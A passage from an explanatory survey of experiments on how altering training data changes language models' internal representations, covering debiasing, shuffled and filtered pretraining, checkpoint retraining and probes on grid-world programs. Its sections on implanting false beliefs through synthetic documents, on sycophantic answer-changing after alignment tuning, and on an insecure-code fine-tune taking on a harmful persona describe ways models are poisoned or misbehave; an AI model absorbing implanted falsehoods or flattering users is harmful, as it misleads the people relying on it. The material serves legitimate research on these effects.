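Gender is a more realistic example of a property that predicts the label without determining it. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) uses a dataset of almost 400,000 short biographies, in which the task is to predict a person's profession. Men and women are unevenly distributed across the professions (only 15% of the software engineers are women, for example), so a classifier can gain accuracy on the training data by using gender.

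They fine-tuned RoBERTa, with a linear output layer on top, on the original biographies and on three altered versions:

- Scrubbing removes first names and words such as "she", "husband" and "Mr".
- Subsampling drops biographies until each profession has as many men as women.
- Oversampling repeats biographies to reach the same balance.

Subsampling produces something close to a control dataset in which the property varies. Gender still differs between biographies, but it no longer predicts the profession.

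To measure bias, they calculated how much more often the classifier correctly identified women's profession than men's, for each profession. They then correlated this gap with the percentage of women in the profession. A high correlation means that the classifier does better on women, relative to men, in professions where women are more common. To measure how easily gender could be extracted from the hidden states, they used compression. This is the number of bits needed to send the gender labels without a probe, divided by the number needed with one. Higher compression means that gender is easier to extract.

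Finally, they ran a test that needs no edit to the hidden states. They froze the fine-tuned RoBERTa, threw away its output layer and trained a new one on the original, unbalanced biographies. The results were:

| Fine-tuning data | Gender compression | Bias correlation | Bias correlation with a new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
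| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling cut the bias correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 and left accuracy at 86.1%. Someone who tested only the model's predictions would conclude that it had largely stopped associating professions with gender. But the difference in compression (4.12 versus 3.57) was not statistically significant, and the correlation rose back to 0.70 with a new output layer.

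The new layer could get its information only from the frozen hidden states, so whatever it used to restore the bias was already in them. The old layer received the same hidden states but used that information much less, because it didn't help on balanced data. In terms of the earlier example with two routes, subsampling mainly changed the weight that the output gave to $r$, while $r$ itself stayed much the same. Replacing the output layer of the model fine-tuned on the original data raised the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.78, so retraining the layer doesn't create much bias by itself.

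A probe trained on gender labels may find information that no output layer would pick up. In this test, the new output layer trains only on professions, so it comes to depend on gender only if gender is easy enough to find and useful enough for the task. The result is therefore a better indication than a probe's of what would happen if somebody reused the debiased model. Orgad and colleagues warn about such reuse because developers often adapt a fine-tuned model to another task.

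They also showed that an output layer can remove the bias without changes to the layers below. When they froze the pretrained RoBERTa from the start and trained only the output layer, the bias correlation was 0.84 with the original data and 0.16 with subsampled data. The hidden states were identical in both cases, so a probe would have given identical results.

The experiment doesn't show whether the new layer restored the bias through gender itself or through something that correlates with it, such as the kind of work a biography describes. The scrubbed model's results suggest that such correlates do play a part. Gender was much harder to read from its hidden states than from the subsampled model's, yet both models had almost the same bias correlation after retraining. How effective a method looks also depends a good deal on the bias measure. The scrubbed model did slightly better than the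 subsampled one on the sum of the gaps over all professions (1.99 compared with 2.16).

Compression also needs a baseline, because it was 5.61 for a RoBERTa with random weights, higher than for the model fine-tuned on the original data. Biographies are full of words like "he" and "she", and even an untrained network's hidden states retain some trace of them. The probing text also affects the score. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes a gender probe that perfectly separates sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". On realistic text, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, the same probe on the same model scores only 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. A claim that fine-tuning made gender harder to read is therefore meaningful only if both models were probed on the same data.

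If extractability measures what a network could use, it should predict behaviour better after retraining than before. It did for most of the bias measures. For example, compression accounted for 5% of the variation in the bias correlation before the output layers were replaced and 30% afterwards. For one measure, based on false positives, the share fell from 35% to 5%.

The representations changed more in a second task, coreference resolution, where a model must work out which person a pronoun refers to. Adding copies of training examples with the genders swapped lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50 and cut the gap in scores between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. With a new output layer trained on the original data, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the model that had never seen the swapped examples. Some of the bias returned, but most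 of the improvement remained, so the added data must have changed the information available in the hidden states.

### When debiasing makes the bias easier to read

Oversampling roughly doubled the extractability of gender in the biographies experiment, although it is meant to reduce bias. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, had found the same effect in inference models. They changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises, rather than the training examples. A deliberately weak model first learns the shortcuts in the data, and examples it can already solve then count less in the main model's loss. Like adding spurious-only examples, this shifts the emphasis to cases where the shortcuts fail.

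The probes tested for word overlap, meaning that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. On MultiNLI, compression for this property was 1.9 in pretrained BERT and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. One of the debiasing methods raised it to 4.9 and also raised accuracy on test pairs where overlap is misleading from 39% to 74%. The two models that did best on these pairs, with 74% and 75%, also encoded overlap most clearly in their hidden states.

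Mendelson and Belinkov compared six to eight models for each of seven combinations of dataset and bias. In six of the seven, the bias was easier to extract from models that improved more on the difficult examples. The exception was negative words on MultiNLI, with a correlation of −0.26. Overlap also became easier to extract as one debiasing method was made stronger, which is better evidence than a comparison between different methods. General linguistic properties such as tense hardly changed in how easily they could be extracted, so the effect was specific to the bias.

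It isn't clear why this happens. A model may need to detect overlap in order to correct for it and avoid answering "entailment" too readily when the words match. If so, the model still uses the property, but in a different way, and neither the probe nor the test accuracy would reveal this. Orgad and colleagues point out that their own results were less consistent, as some methods lowered extractability and others raised it. Either way, a probe score can't measure how biased a model's predictions are.

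It is easier to study where information goes when a network stops showing a feature if the model is small. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) trained a small model to suppress a feature in its output, and found that useful information about the feature could survive just below an output unit's activation threshold. Restoring a single number from an earlier checkpoint brought part of the feature back. When the internal representation could also change during training, the same repair could fail. This is a good reason to report which weights could change when interpreting a retrained output layer. The feature in this study was a known input coordinate, and the findings may not carry over to large language models.

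### Larger language models

Most of these experiments used networks with around 100 million parameters, and the LSTMs were smaller. Current language models are far larger and go through several stages of fine-tuning on data that nobody designed as a controlled comparison.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined alignment tuning in several families of open models. This tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. The paper studied seven biases in which a model changes its answer in response to an irrelevant cue, such as a user suggesting the wrong option. Base models almost never did this, but the tuned models did. In the tuned models, each bias had a direction in the hidden states that a probe could read, and editing that direction changed the model's behaviour.

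The researchers then looked for signs of these biases in the base models. They gave a base model prompts on which its tuned version had either given in or resisted, and trained a probe on the base model's hidden states to predict which had happened. Some of the probe's success came from the content of the questions, so they subtracted a baseline for this. For the bias where the user suggests an answer, the cue added 0.17 to the probe's score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For five other biases, it added only 0.03 on average. They concluded that alignment tuning amplifies a weak direction three- to fivefold and makes it control behaviour.

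Lovering and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may not help a model to use a feature that isn't already easy to extract after pretraining. Here, though, most of the biases were barely readable before tuning, and the tuned models still came to depend on them. The two results aren't in direct conflict, because alignment tuning uses far more data than the 2,000 examples in the grammar experiments and doesn't set two features against each other. Alignment tuning also changes many things at once, so comparing the base and tuned models can't show which training examples were responsible. The base models aren't a clean baseline either, since the developers of Qwen2.5, one of the model families, used earlier assistant models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it.

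Some studies have made controlled changes to language models' training data, but mostly at smaller scales or with tests of behaviour alone. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of a spurious correlation in training data about individuals, using models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. With stronger correlations, the models recalled fewer facts correctly. They were also less likely to say "I don't know" when asked about 5,000 people who weren't in the training data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) used a similar design, adding features such as dates to correct answers at controlled rates and then testing the models on examples where the pattern didn't hold. Behavioural tests like these can show that a model picked up a shortcut, but without probes or a retrained output layer, they can't show whether removing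 the shortcut from the data changed the model's representations or only how it uses them.

In language models, the spurious feature can also be part of what the model learns to write, a case the classification experiments didn't cover. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) discusses models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which can also take on a harmful persona. It calls such a correlation spurious if the task and the persona are independent in the broad range of text used for pretraining. It argues that a persona that was improbable under the model produces a larger weight update than the task does, so the model learns it readily. This is almost the reverse of the prediction based on extractability, which is that a model favors features that are already easy to extract from its representations. Both could be right, because the extractability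 prediction concerns features of the model's input, while the persona argument concerns features of the text it is trained to produce. A study of fine-tuning data should therefore specify whether it is changing input or output features before it uses a probe score to predict what the model will learn.

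## Pretraining text that is scrambled, filtered or rewritten

A pretrained network already encodes a great deal before fine-tuning, which limits what researchers can learn by changing the fine-tuning data. In the experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, for example, most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors. To find out which features of the text produced a representation, researchers have to change the pretraining text.

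### Shuffled sentences

English relies on word order to show who did what to whom. If models like BERT do well because they learn grammar, pretraining them on text without word order should make them much worse. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested this by pretraining RoBERTa on 16 GB of books and Wikipedia articles, with every sentence shuffled so that no word kept its place. "The boy with the keys locks the door" might become "keys locks the door with the boy the". Pretraining each model took up to 72 hours on 64 GPUs.

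A shuffled sentence still shows which words occur together. To remove that information as well, they made another corpus of the same size by drawing words at random according to their frequency. They probed the pretrained models, and separately fine-tuned them on ordinary task data with the word order intact. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Measure | Natural text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
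|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (PAWS), after fine-tuning | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Inference (MultiNLI), after fine-tuning | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| MLP probe for grammatical dependencies | 80.4 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| Probe for subject number | 85.1 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| Choosing the verb form, with no fine-tuning or probe | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

On the tasks scored by accuracy, the shuffled model was on average 3.3 points worse than the natural one, while the random-words model was 18 points worse. Sinha and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together.

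The task scores can't show how much the models learned about word order in pretraining, because the models could also learn it during fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning data too, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks but only slightly on two, one of which was recognising duplicate questions. Those two tasks therefore seem to require little knowledge of word order.

The last two rows of the table are the most useful here. A probe could read subject number from the shuffled model almost as well as from the natural one. But when another noun came between the subject and the verb, the shuffled model chose the correct verb form (such as "locks" or "lock") 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In most other sentences, a probe can probably guess the subject's number from the nouns present without identifying the subject, which would explain why its accuracy barely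 dropped. The shuffled model was also never trained on sentences in their normal order, which may have further lowered its score on the verb test.

The dependency probe shows why a baseline matters. It scored 74.2% on the model trained on random words, which could not have learned anything about how words combine. Learning from real sentences can therefore account for at most about 6 points of the natural model's 80.4%. The random-words model even scored higher than the shuffled one, although the shuffled model's scores varied widely between training runs (standard deviation of 6 points).

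### What the shuffling left behind

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) showed in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled text still contained information about word order. This was mainly because Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the text before RoBERTa's tokenizer split less common words into pieces, such as "unlocking" into "un", "lock" and "ing". The shuffling therefore moved whole words and left their pieces next to each other in the right order, so a model could learn that neighbouring positions tend to belong together.

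Short sentences were another source, since shuffling a few words often leaves some neighbouring pairs intact. Some words also correlate with sentence length. "Thank", for example, is common in short, formulaic sentences, so it is a clue to how near the end of the sentence is.

Ravishankar and colleagues looked for word order in the models by training a linear probe to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence, given the words' hidden states. They also trained a linear regression to predict a word's position. For comparison, they used a model that Sinha and colleagues had pretrained on natural text without position embeddings, the vectors RoBERTa uses to represent each token's position in the sentence.

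| Model | Which word came first, 2,000 training examples | Same, 10,000 examples | Position ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 81.5% | 80.4% | 0.68 |
| Shuffled sentences | 66.0% | 71.8% | 0.60 |
| No position embeddings | 50.4% | 50.2% | 0.03 |

We think these probes are weaker evidence than they look. The test sentences were in their normal order, and the first two models received each token's position as part of the input. A probe might recover some of this position information even from an untrained network, and the comparison doesn't include an untrained network with position embeddings. The scores therefore show that the shuffled model's hidden states contain word positions, but not that the model learned about order from the shuffled text.

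The stronger evidence comes from small versions of RoBERTa that the researchers trained, changing only the text. They measured how similar the learned position embeddings were to one another, since a regular pattern across nearby positions means that a model has learned something about distance. Shuffling words before splitting them into pieces left a clear pattern, and shuffling the pieces after the split left a fainter one. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pieces across the whole corpus. It came back when they drew words at random but used different word frequencies for short and long sentences, which confirmed that sentence length alone can reveal some information about order.

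They also tested the original models on harder tasks. On six that depend more on context, the shuffled model was 8.1 points worse than the natural one on average, compared with 3.3 on the earlier tasks. In one of the six, the model has to identify what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". The natural model scored 73.5% and the shuffled model 62.9%, about the same as the model without position embeddings (63.1%).

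The original scores are still valid, but they describe models that had lost most, but not all, information about word order. Anyone who removes information from training data should check that it is gone before interpreting the results. One way is to measure what remains in the text, as Ravishankar and colleagues did by counting the neighbouring pairs that were left. Another is to train a model that can't have the information, such as one without position embeddings, and see whether the model trained on altered text does better.

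### Deleting a construction

Filtered-corpus training is more precise than shuffling, which damages every sentence. It deletes only the sentences that contain a particular construction and trains a new model on the rest. If the new model can still handle the construction, it must have learned to do so from other sentences.

In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021), Jumelet, Denić and colleagues introduced the method and combined it with probes. They studied negative polarity items, which are words such as "any" and "ever". "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is acceptable, but "Mary ate any cookies" is not. These words generally need a downward monotone context, in which a general statement implies a more specific one. For example, "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies", but "Mary ate cookies" does not imply "Mary ate chocolate cookies".

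The researchers trained LSTM language models on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. A linear probe of the hidden state just before the polarity item distinguished the two kinds of context with 97% accuracy. But language models are trained to predict the next word, so the probe might only have detected that "any" or "ever" was likely to come next. To rule this out, the researchers deleted every sentence with a polarity item from the training text and trained new models. Probe accuracy on these models was still 95%.

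The probe showed whether the model distinguishes the contexts where "any" belongs. Testing how the model uses the word couldn't show this, because the model had never seen it.

The probe might also have memorised words that mark the contexts, such as "rarely" and "sometimes". So Jumelet and colleagues trained it on eight types of context and tested it on a ninth. Accuracy was lower but usually well above chance. For ordinary negation it was 91% in the original models and 86% in the filtered ones, and for "only" it was 94% and 95%. Accuracy was lowest for superlatives, at 66% and 57%. The models had therefore learned a fairly general distinction, though it didn't cover every type of context equally well.

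A model could still learn about a construction from other text after every example of it is removed. In a later thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) concludes that language models can generalise from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that don't contain the construction but are informative about it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to find such sentences for 15 grammatical phenomena. One was the rule that requires "themselves" instead of "herself" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves".

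They used influence functions, which estimate from a model's gradients how much each training sentence affects a chosen output. After setting aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained. For all 15 phenomena and all five models tested, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median difference was about 12 points.

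The effect was also specific. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, and on any other by 0.3. In the five cases where a comparison was possible, removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences containing the construction itself. Good performance after filtering is therefore not evidence that the rule is built into a model or that the model doesn't need data to learn it. The largest drops were mostly for phenomena that the original models had not learned well, so the method provides less evidence about how models learn robust abilities.

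### Rewriting documents from a checkpoint

Training from scratch is too expensive for most large models, so Nadkarni and colleagues retrained from checkpoints instead. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose developers have published the training data and checkpoints. Their study of factual knowledge had five steps:

1. Choose the test items. They selected facts, such as the capital of France, that a model first answered correctly at a given checkpoint and kept answering correctly until a much later one.
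2. Match documents to the items. In the text the model saw just before that checkpoint, they searched for documents that mention both parts of a fact, here "France" and "Paris".
3. Alter the documents. They replaced the matches with unrelated documents from the next part of the training data.
4. Retrain from the checkpoint before the altered text. The remaining documents, their order and the training settings stayed the same. This took 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one.
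5. Compare the result with a model retrained on the original text, both on the chosen facts and on all the other facts as a control.

The last step compares the altered model with one retrained on unchanged text, because training across many GPUs isn't exactly repeatable. In a related study with multiple-choice questions, models retrained on unchanged text answered only 78% to 90% of the chosen questions correctly, although the original checkpoint had answered all of them correctly. Comparing the altered model with the original checkpoint would have mixed that loss with the effect of the altered text. In the experiments on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each run five times.

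Removing the documents that mentioned both parts of a fact (0.5% to 4.7% of the text) made the models less accurate on the chosen facts. But their accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than if they had always given the most common answer for that type of fact. Removing every document that mentioned either part stopped the models from learning the facts, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the text. When relevant documents were moved to an earlier point in training, models learned more of the facts early. Accuracy on the other facts hardly changed, so the effects weren't due to general damage to the models.

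A document's mention of both "Paris" and "France" is only a rough sign that it states the fact. When the researchers checked a sample of the matching documents, only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question. The models may also have learned some of the facts from earlier text, which the experiment left unchanged.

To test gender bias, they asked the model which person the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." They selected pairs of sentences where the model was right when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession and wrong when it didn't. Then they found documents that mentioned those professions and swapped the gender of the stereotypical pronouns. After retraining, both models were less biased about professions stereotyped as male and those stereotyped as female, and the effect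 was larger in the smaller model. The swapped pronouns didn't have to refer to the person with that profession, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pronouns that did from the effect of other pronouns in the same document.

### What a probe would add

All these results are about the models' answers, so they don't show whether swapping the pronouns weakened the association between "developer" and men or mainly made the models rely on it less, as Orgad and colleagues found with balanced biographies.

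To distinguish the two, one could train a probe to predict a profession's stereotypical gender from its hidden state, using sentences without pronouns and testing the probe on professions it hasn't seen. If the probe did worse on the model trained on swapped pronouns, the new text probably weakened the association itself. If it did equally well while the bias fell, later layers probably use the association differently. The repeated runs on unchanged text would show how much the probe's accuracy varies by chance.

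A probe could also help check whether a model has learned a fact. A model that stops answering "Paris" might still encode the right answer at some layer without giving it enough weight in the output. The missing documents would then have affected the model's ability to retrieve the fact, and someone who tested only its answers would wrongly conclude that it never learned the fact.

### Implanting false facts

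An already trained model can also learn from invented documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used such documents to make models believe false claims, and tested the result with both questions and probes. For each claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had a language model write 40,000 documents in which the claim was true, including news articles and textbook passages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages, and compared this method with stating the claim in the prompt and with editing the model's weights directly.

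The 24 claims ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods. After training on the documents, the model usually applied a claim in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven. It also tended to defend the claim when another model argued against it. The prompted model also used the claim but often gave it up when challenged, and editing the weights worked poorly throughout.

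To test whether the model represented the claims as true, the researchers trained a linear probe on its hidden states for 200 true and false general-knowledge statements. They then applied the probe to pairs of statements, one with the implanted false claim and one with the real fact, and counted a success only if it classified the false claim as true and the fact as false. Training on documents usually met this criterion, except for the most obvious falsehoods.

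Prompting did too, even though the prompted model was much quicker to abandon the claim. So the probe doesn't measure how firmly a model holds a belief. It may detect what the model treats as true in the current context, which a prompt can change without changing what the model has learned.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test for any remaining difference between implanted and genuine facts. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on all but one of the 60 topics, then tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

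They describe the facts that the probe missed as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. That is a little too strong, because the probe was limited to a single direction that worked across all topics, and a direction specific to one of the claims could still exist.

Implantation was least successful for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether the model "believes" the claim therefore depends on how it is tested, which a single performance score would not show.

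Warnings that the documents were false did little to stop the model from adopting their claims, except for the most obvious falsehoods. But the model did not adopt the claims when the researchers trained it on conversations with an instruction to pretend the claims were true and then tested it without the instruction. So the effect of false content can depend heavily on how the training data present it.

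### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training on thousands of documents about one subject also affects how a model processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared models' hidden states on ordinary web pages before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference over the first five tokens. In a model trained on false baking advice, this average pointed to words such as "culinary", although the web pages were unrelated to baking. Adding more of this average to the hidden states made the model write text like its fine-tuning data.

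The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that could see these traces worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, asking each at most five questions. Without the traces, the best agent did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The traces affect how the models perform. Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each hidden state along the average difference with its value in the original model, which made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. In two of the three models, it also improved predictions of unrelated text, as one would expect if the trace were a form of overfitting. As a control, they made the same replacement along differences between randomly chosen hidden states of the original model, which generally had little effect. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, was more sensitive to any replacement,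 so its result on unrelated text is hard to interpret.

A trace like this can mislead a probe that researchers train on one model and apply to another. Suppose fine-tuning adds roughly the same vector $\delta$ to every hidden state. For a linear probe with weights $\theta$ and constant $b$, the score becomes

$$\theta^\top (h + \delta) + b = (\theta^\top h + b) + \theta^\top \delta$$

so every input's score moves by the same amount. If that amount is 2, a statement that scored −1 on the original model (a 27% probability of being true) now scores +1 (73%). The probe would report that the model had come to regard many statements as true, including ones on subjects that the fine-tuning never touched.

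Training a new probe on the fine-tuned model avoids this, because the constant $b$ can adjust. Slocum and colleagues did so and also used paired statements, which gave further protection because a constant shift can't make a false statement look true and a true one look false at the same time.

A new probe can still go wrong if the trace is stronger for some inputs than others. A probe meant to detect falsehood might instead detect that a statement resembles the fine-tuning documents. Slocum and colleagues found signs of this. Their synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, and the stricter probe relied partly on features for how normal a text seems. To control for such cues, they had included the implanted true facts, which came from the same kind of documents, in the probe's training data. When they left these facts out, the probe caught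 more of the false claims about past events, so it was probably detecting implantation as well as falsehood.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data makes the traces much weaker. Minder and colleagues found a substantial reduction with just one web page for every ten synthetic documents. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, mixing in unrelated text also weakened the implanted belief, so a study that uses this method needs to check again that the model learned the claim.

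## Training data generated by a known process

Shuffled sentences turned out to contain unintended traces of word order. Unintended information like this is hard to rule out in natural text because no one fully knows how the text was produced. Researchers who generate the training data themselves know every variable that produced it, including those that never appear in the text. They can also work out what the data would have been under different rules.

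A structural causal model describes the process that generates the training data. It lists the variables and gives a rule for computing each one from the variables that influence it. The process starts from exogenous variables, whose causes are outside the model. A variable is latent if it helps to produce the text but doesn't appear in it. A probe can test whether a language model trained only on the text encodes the latent variables.

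### A robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. Their programs used five actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 actions and ran each one on five random 8×8 grids. Each training example consisted of the five starting grids and five final grids, followed by the program. The starting grids and the actions are exogenous. Each later grid follows from the previous grid and the action the robot takes, and the grids between the first and the last are latent.

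They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch to predict the next token of these examples. When given new pairs of starting and final grids, it wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. Keeping track of the intermediate grids should help it do this. For example, if the robot is one square away from its final position and facing it, the next action is probably "move".

To see whether the model encoded the intermediate grids, Jin and Rinard saved its hidden states as it wrote each program and averaged them over the layers. They trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it was facing an obstacle. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a one-layer MLP and 82.3% for a two-layer MLP.

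The probe might have learned to run the program itself, using a record of the starting grids and the actions so far. Hewitt and Liang's random labels can't test this explanation, because random grids would have no connection to the actions. So Jin and Rinard needed a control that kept the programs but changed what the actions meant.

### Changing what the actions mean

Jin and Rinard's simplest control swaps the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right". They ran every generated program again from the same starting grids under the swapped rules, which produced different intermediate grids, and trained a new probe to predict these grids from the original hidden states. The new probe should do as well as the original if the hidden states contain only a record of the program, but worse if they encode the actual grids.

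Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, turned this idea into a formal test. Let $M$ be the real process, $M'$ an alternative, and $\text{acc}(A, B)$ the probe's accuracy when the model trains on process $A$ and the probe is fitted and tested on $B$. The process affects this accuracy both through the model's training and through the labels for the probe. To isolate the first route, we change only the model's training process. This gives two mediated effects, one for each choice of probe labels:

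$$\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{acc}(M', M') - \text{acc}(M, M')$$

These have the same form as the mediated effects defined earlier, but the outcome is the probe's accuracy instead of the model's performance. Measuring either one directly requires training a second model on $M'$. Jin and Rinard proved that this is unnecessary for establishing that both are positive, provided that $M'$ is a valid baseline, meaning that

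$$\text{acc}(M', M') \ge \text{acc}(M, M) \qquad (1)$$

$$\text{acc}(M, M') \ge \text{acc}(M', M) \qquad (2)$$

In other words, $M'$ must be at least as easy to probe as $M$, both when the model trained on the process being probed (1) and when it trained on the other one (2). If $\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M, M') > 0$, then

$$\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M) \ge \text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M, M') > 0 \quad \text{by (2)}$$

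$$\text{acc}(M', M') - \text{acc}(M, M') \ge \text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M, M') > 0 \quad \text{by (1)}$$

The right-hand difference needs only the original model and two probes. Here is an example with invented accuracies:

| | Probe on $M$ | Probe on $M'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on $M$ | 80% | 72% |
| Model trained on $M'$ | 70% | 83% |

The original model gives the top row, where the difference is 80 − 72 = 8 points. Both conditions hold, since 83 ≥ 80 and 72 ≥ 70. The mediated effects are 80 − 70 = 10 points and 83 − 72 = 11 points, so 8 points is a lower bound on both.

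Suppose that $M'$ is simply harder than $M$, and probes score 80% on $M$ and 70% on $M'$ whichever process the model trained on. The top row shows a 10-point difference, but both mediated effects are zero. The proof doesn't apply because both conditions fail.

Checking the conditions directly would require the retraining that the proof is meant to avoid, so they need a separate argument. When two actions are swapped, that argument is symmetry. The programs are random and action names have no meaning to an untrained model, so training on $M'$ amounts to training on $M$ with two names exchanged. Both conditions therefore hold with equality on average over training runs. If three actions exchange meanings in a cycle, symmetry still guarantees (1) but not (2), because undoing the change requires the reverse cycle. Jin and Rinard used a three-way change of this kind in the 2024 paper, and found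 nearly identical results when they swapped only "move" and "turn left".

The scores from the 2023 experiment, for the grid after the latest action, were:

| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All five actions reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse on the alternative rules. For the swap, the gap was about 6 points with a linear probe and 2 with the MLPs. These gaps were small partly because the swapped rules are similar to the real ones. When no obstacle is in the way, the robot's path under the swap mirrors its real path, so a capable probe can work out one from the other. A small gap therefore doesn't mean the model learned little about the grids.

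The gaps in the last column are larger but harder to interpret. Under the reassigned rules, four of the five actions turn the robot, compared with two under the real rules. The robot's direction is therefore probably harder to track regardless of what the model has learned, so condition (1) may fail.

Even the swap may not be a perfectly matched control. The hidden states came from prompts whose final grids followed the real rules. Those final grids are a good clue to the real intermediate grids, especially near the end of a program, and a poorer clue to the alternative ones. A probe could exploit this difference without the model having worked out anything. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a useful check, which is to count a representation as learned only if an equally simple function can't read the same information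 from the input. It would also help to run the model on text whose final grids follow the alternative rules.

### Bound and free outcomes

Even when the experimenter knows the latent variables, the training data may not determine them. Suppose the only training example is a program in which the robot puts down a marker and then turns right. This example fits the normal rules, but it also fits rules under which "put marker" sends the robot to a random square and "turn right" returns it to its original square, puts down the marker and turns it right. Both sets of rules are consistent with the text, but they imply different grid states between the two instructions.

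Jin and Rinard call a latent variable's value in a particular case bound if every candidate causal model that fits the training data gives it the same value, and free otherwise. The classification therefore depends on which candidate models the researcher considers. In the grid-world data, no training example shows the result of fewer than six actions, so the grids early in a program are the obvious place to look for free values.

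Fitting and testing the probe on different kinds of outcome gives four experiments:

| Probe fitted on | Tested on bound outcomes | Tested on free outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bound outcomes | Deductive knowledge: does the model encode what the data determine? | Inductive bias: does the same encoding extend to cases the data leave open? |
| Free outcomes | Deductive bias: is the encoding of open cases consistent with the data? | Inductive knowledge: does the model encode the real values in open cases? |

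The top right combination is the most informative about how the model generalises. The probe is trained only on cases where the training data determine the answer, so it can succeed on the others only if the model applies the real rules to them and encodes the results in a similar form. Jin and Rinard found that the representations generalised to new sequences of actions. The model had apparently learned the real rules rather than others that fit its training data equally well.

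### Whether the representation improves performance

A positive mediated effect supports the claim that the training data caused the representation, because it means that training on the real rules made the resulting grids easier to read from the hidden states. It does not show that the representation helps the model write correct programs, because every term in the proof is a probe's accuracy.

The 2023 paper compared the probe scores with how often the model wrote a correct program. Over the second half of training, the scores accounted for 82% to 90% of the variation in that rate. But many things improve together as a model trains, so a correlation across checkpoints can't show that one caused the other.

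*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) tested the link to performance more directly with transformers that solve Rubik's Cubes. The text contains the scrambled cube and the moves that solve it, but not the colours after each move. Some of the models were trained to predict these colours as well as the moves. This made the colours easier to read with a probe, and the models solved more cubes after further training with reinforcement learning.

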